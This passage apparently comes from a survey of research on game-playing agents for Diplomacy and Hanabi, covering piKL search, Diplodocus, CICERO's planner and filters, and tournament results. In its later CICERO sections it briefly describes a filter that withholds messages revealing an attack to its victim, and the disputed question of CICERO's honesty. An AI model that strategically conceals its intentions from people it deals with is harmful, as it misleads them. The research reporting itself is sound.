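Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method in chess and Go, already included a similar penalty. It explores possible continuations and favors moves that a policy network considers likely. Jacob and colleagues point out that this approximately maximizes value with a KL penalty, although the divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the network's policy to the agent's. The team gave the search networks trained on human games and varied how strongly it favored the moves those networks considered likely, instead of tuning it for strength as programmers normally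 do.

With the best setting, accuracy at predicting the moves of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 rose from 53.2% for Maia1900 alone to 54.4%, and the same setting won 88% of games against Maia1900 without search. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%, with a win rate of about 88% against the network alone. For chess players rated 1100 to 1199, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, so a model of them benefits more from search. Accuracy fell when the penalty was too weak. The strongest chess setting won 94% of its games, but its accuracy was 52.4%, lower than that of Maia1900 alone.

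In Diplomacy, search only matched the imitation policy's accuracy. The paper does not explain why this differs from the chess result. A likely reason is that the Diplomacy search varies only one turn and relies on values learned from tens of thousands of games, while each Maia chess network learned from about ten million.

The team also tried piKL in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. Two copies of a network trained on human games averaged 8.8 points out of a possible 25. When both copies added piKL search at λ = 10, they averaged 15.2 and still predicted human moves as well as the network alone. λ is larger here because Hanabi scores cover a wider range. The search avoided many gross mistakes while keeping the human conventions for giving hints.

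In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the idea and tested it with people. They used piKL to model human partners of different skill levels, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play well with that model, penalizing unusual moves. During play, the agent ran another piKL search to prevent serious errors. They called the combination piKL3 and compared it with an agent trained, without the penalty, to play alongside a plain imitation policy.

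Hu and colleagues had 56 volunteers each play one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without telling them which partner was which. The volunteers averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the other agent and 14.5 with the experts, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. In about 110 games per agent with expert partners, piKL3 averaged 22.23 points and the other agent 21.21. The difference had a p-value of 0.097, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that piKL3 was the better partner.

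### Search without learning

piKL-HedgeBot used its improved policy only to choose moves. Its value network still estimated what would happen if everyone went on to play like the imitation policy, and nothing the search found went back into training. DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU did learn from their own searches, but without a penalty they moved away from human play. Jacob and colleagues left open what would happen if reinforcement learning used the penalized search, so that the networks could improve over many games while the anchor kept them close to human play.

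## Diplodocus and the planner inside CICERO (2022)

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues put a version of piKL into DORA's self-play training. They called the resulting agent Diplodocus and entered it in a tournament with 62 people.

### A range of λ

piKL-HedgeBot used a single λ for every player, including itself, and this forced a compromise. A λ low enough to make the agent strong also made its simulated opponents care little about human habits.

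DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL", avoids the compromise. In each round of the search, every simulated player draws a λ at random from a range of values and follows the piKL formula for that λ, so some simulated players stay close to the anchor policy while others play mostly for score. When the search ends, the agent itself plays the policy for a low λ. The simulated opponents don't adapt to this choice, because real opponents can't know it.

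Diplodocus draws λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability and plays its own moves with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it draws from higher values and plays with λ = 0.01, so that its openings are more varied and closer to human play.

Using a range of λ values also allows for more human error. Suppose people play two actions equally often, but one is worth 5 percentage points more than the other. At λ = 0.01, piKL gives the worse action a probability of 0.7%. If the gap is 20 points, the probability drops to two in a billion, which is far too low for a human opponent. Averaging the predictions over Diplodocus's four λ values raises these probabilities to about 10% and 3%.

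### Self-play with an anchor

Diplodocus's training follows DORA's, except that DiL-piKL replaces regret matching and an imitation policy serves as a fixed anchor. The value network therefore learns how positions turn out when all players play well but still somewhat like humans. This makes it more accurate than piKL-HedgeBot's network in positions that only an exact defense can hold, because that network's estimates factored in blunders.

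The team trained Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. During training, Diplodocus-High's score against six HedgeBots improved while its network continued to predict human moves well. DORA and a version of DORA that started from human data did far worse on both measures.

In games among agents drawn at random from a pool of eight, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. HumanDNVI-NPU averaged 20%, DORA 13% and the original SearchBot 7%. Five of the eight agents used DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus, so the games against people are the more important test.

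### The 200-game tournament

Each tournament game had one agent and six people. The people knew that one of the seven players was an agent, but not which one. FAIR paid them by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each. Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games, using an Elo rating that adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the power each player was assigned.

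| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

This BRBot learned through self-play, in games where one player optimized only its score and the other six followed the imitation policy. It is a different agent from the BRBot that Gray and colleagues tested.

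Both versions of Diplodocus clearly beat an equal share of 14.3%, so they were strong players in this field. The results do not show that they were better than the best humans, or even BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that gap is nearly 6. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, which makes it a mediocre player among people.

The tournament's games were supposed to end at random from game year 1909 onward, on a schedule that the players knew and the agents had trained for. The contractor running the tournament mistakenly ended roughly the first 80 games too early, and nobody knows whom this helped.

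In blind reviews, the three experts who rated DORA poorly judged seven games by each of the four agents. Two picked Diplodocus-Low as the strongest, calling it "exceptional" and "very strong". The third picked Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". Each expert saw different games, which may explain part of the disagreement. One expert found Diplodocus-High tactically excellent but uncooperative, and predicted that its style "will not hold up in press games".

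### CICERO as parallel work

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) presented CICERO as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in full-press Diplomacy.

CICERO had nearly finished its league games against people, which ran from 19 August to 13 October 2022, when the Diplodocus paper appeared on 11 October. All eight people behind Diplodocus also worked on CICERO, and both agents use the DiL-piKL search. But CICERO has its own networks, which the team trained with a different self-play method.

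CICERO combines a planner with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webdiplomacy.net. The planner chooses CICERO's moves and what to propose to other players, and the language model writes the proposals as messages.

### One turn of the planner

In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe the planner in detail. It runs again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message:

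1. An imitation policy reads the board and CICERO's conversations and predicts every player's orders. This policy is the anchor. Together with a second policy, which comes from self-play and does not read messages, it supplies 35 candidate actions per player.
2. For each of the other six players, CICERO runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between itself and that player alone. The self-play policy fills in orders for the remaining five.
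3. CICERO combines the six predictions into one forecast of what everyone else will do.
4. It chooses its own action against that forecast.

Diplodocus planned moves for all seven players at once. In a game with private messages, that would let a simulated France react to a secret deal between CICERO and Austria. CICERO avoided this by planning with one partner at a time.

Predicting each player's actions separately creates another problem, because the other players make private deals too. Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and CICERO can't see which. If it gives each province a 50% probability for both players and treats their choices as independent, their predicted orders match only half the time. Suppose they match 80% of the time under the self-play policy, which learned how players' actions are correlated. Each matching pair of orders then has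 a probability of 40% instead of 25%, so CICERO multiplies its weight by 1.6, and it multiplies the weight of each mismatched pair by 0.4. CICERO does this for 1,000 sampled combinations of the other players' actions.

For its own move, CICERO picks the action with the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score against the forecast $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor's probability for the action, given the conversation. If the conversation makes one action ten times as likely as another, that action gains a bonus of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of score. CICERO departs from the action its messages suggest only when it expects the other action to score higher by more than this bonus. When it predicts other players' actions, it uses a range of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, so the conversation influences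 those predictions more than its own choice.

An agent that relied on imitation alone would be easy to manipulate. In one test position, the imitation policy gave a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the policy then gave Belgium an 85% probability. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the policy had learned this correlation but not its cause. The planner corrects for this by also checking whether the move is good for England.

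### A value function for players who talk

CICERO's value function does not take messages as input. Simulating conversations in millions of training positions would have taken too much compute, so the team relied on the effects of talk already present in human games. If two players made a deal, their orders fit together. An imitation policy that predicts the orders of all seven players jointly can learn such patterns without access to the messages.

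The team therefore replaced the separate anchor for each player with a joint one:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right).$$

In this formula, *a* is a combination of seven actions, τ(*a*) is the probability that people play that combination, and $Q_i(a_i)$ is the expected score of player *i*'s action. With 35 candidate actions per player, there are 64 billion combinations, so the training procedure samples some of them and moves the policy a small step toward the result.

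Brown and colleagues compared value functions in two settings, one with opponents that coordinated their orders and one with search agents that acted independently:

| Training of the value function | Against six coordinating agents | Among independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games | 45% | 17% |
| Diplodocus's self-play method | 47% | 26% |
| CICERO's self-play method | 55% | 22% |

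The standard errors are about one point. Each self-play method did best under the conditions it was designed for, which is good evidence that CICERO needed its own value function.

### Intents and filters

The planner steers the language model through intents. An intent contains the action CICERO means to play and an action for its partner, the player it is writing to. To choose the partner's action, the planner considers those that the partner might plausibly accept and that people might propose at that point in the conversation, then picks the one that helps CICERO most.

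Messages in old games have no such labels, and the orders players submitted are a poor substitute because people lie and change their minds. The team trained a model to infer the intended orders from the conversation, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. On 194 hand-labeled messages, its predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version. Experts rated messages the language model wrote in 126 positions, and judged 93% consistent with CICERO's plan when the model used intents and 83% when it did not.

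Filters check each message before CICERO sends it. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in the league they rejected 53% of the messages the language model generated. Another filter uses the planner to estimate how a message would change the recipient's play, and removes some of the messages that would hurt CICERO most, such as those that reveal an attack to its victim.

### The league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. According to the CICERO paper, its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. The top player in that group averaged 35% over 11 games.

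The organizers did not tell CICERO's opponents that they were playing against a program until the research was over. Brown and colleagues cite experience with the no-press agents as one reason. Several people in the earlier experiments said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was. Such attacks make an agent score below its real strength, and conversation would give people many more clues to its identity. The drawback of secrecy is that the league result is weak evidence of how CICERO would do against people who know they are playing a program.

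### How much of CICERO's strength was the planner?

Brown and colleagues removed parts of CICERO and ran simulated games. The imitation agent in these games wrote messages and chose moves as a human might, but did not plan.

| One agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO with a value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
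| CICERO without sending or reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

An agent that plans without talking does much better than one that talks without planning when the opponents are six CICEROs, but worse when they are six imitation agents. Games against imitation agents exaggerate the value of talk, because these agents play more cooperatively the more messages they receive, almost regardless of what the messages contain.

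Conversation helped CICERO coordinate with people. In the league games, an average of 2.6 support moves per game between CICERO and another player matched the move they were meant to support. The average would have been 2.1 with the orders CICERO would have given before any conversation, and 1.6 with Diplodocus-High's orders. The human players averaged 3.5.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, independently tested how much communication helps CICERO. They ran 180 games among seven CICEROs, only three of which could send messages. In a third of the games the three wrote freely, in a third only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The better of the first two conditions added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia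 added 2.8. CICEROs appear to gain little from talking to each other, but these games didn't measure how much CICERO gains from talking to people.

The team also ran 24 games with two to four human players and CICERO in the other seats. CICERO won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. It clearly did better than the humans. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 centers, compared with their 1.0.

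These players knew they faced a program and could identify it fairly reliably by the end of a game. They entered their planned orders before each negotiation, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could tell when a suggestion changed someone's plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9%. The software that detected persuasion made errors, but the difference is large. CICERO's honesty is disputed. Its creators call it largely honest, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it broke fewer commitments than people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

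Together, the tests suggest that CICERO beat people mainly because it planned better. Its messages were good enough to win cooperation but less persuasive than its opponents'. Nobody has tested this directly by entering a silent CICERO in a full-press league.

### Language models in the no-press game

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a general language model, Llama 3 8B, to play no-press Diplomacy. Like DipNet, the model chooses orders one unit at a time. Its training data came from games played by DipNet, with piKL-hedge estimating the value of each action, so the model learned from FAIR's search method. The paper estimates that the model needed 1.5% as much data as CICERO.

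In 1v6 games among five agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, CICERO 20.8%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. All of them played without search, so CICERO did not have its planner. Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM also scored more than an equal share against six copies of CICERO that used search. They did not test it against Diplodocus, which FAIR had built for the no-press game, or against people.

General language models without such training were much weaker in 2025. In a pool where DipLLM scored 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 16.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.6%. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general language models could play complete full-press games. Larger models generally did better, but the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders.
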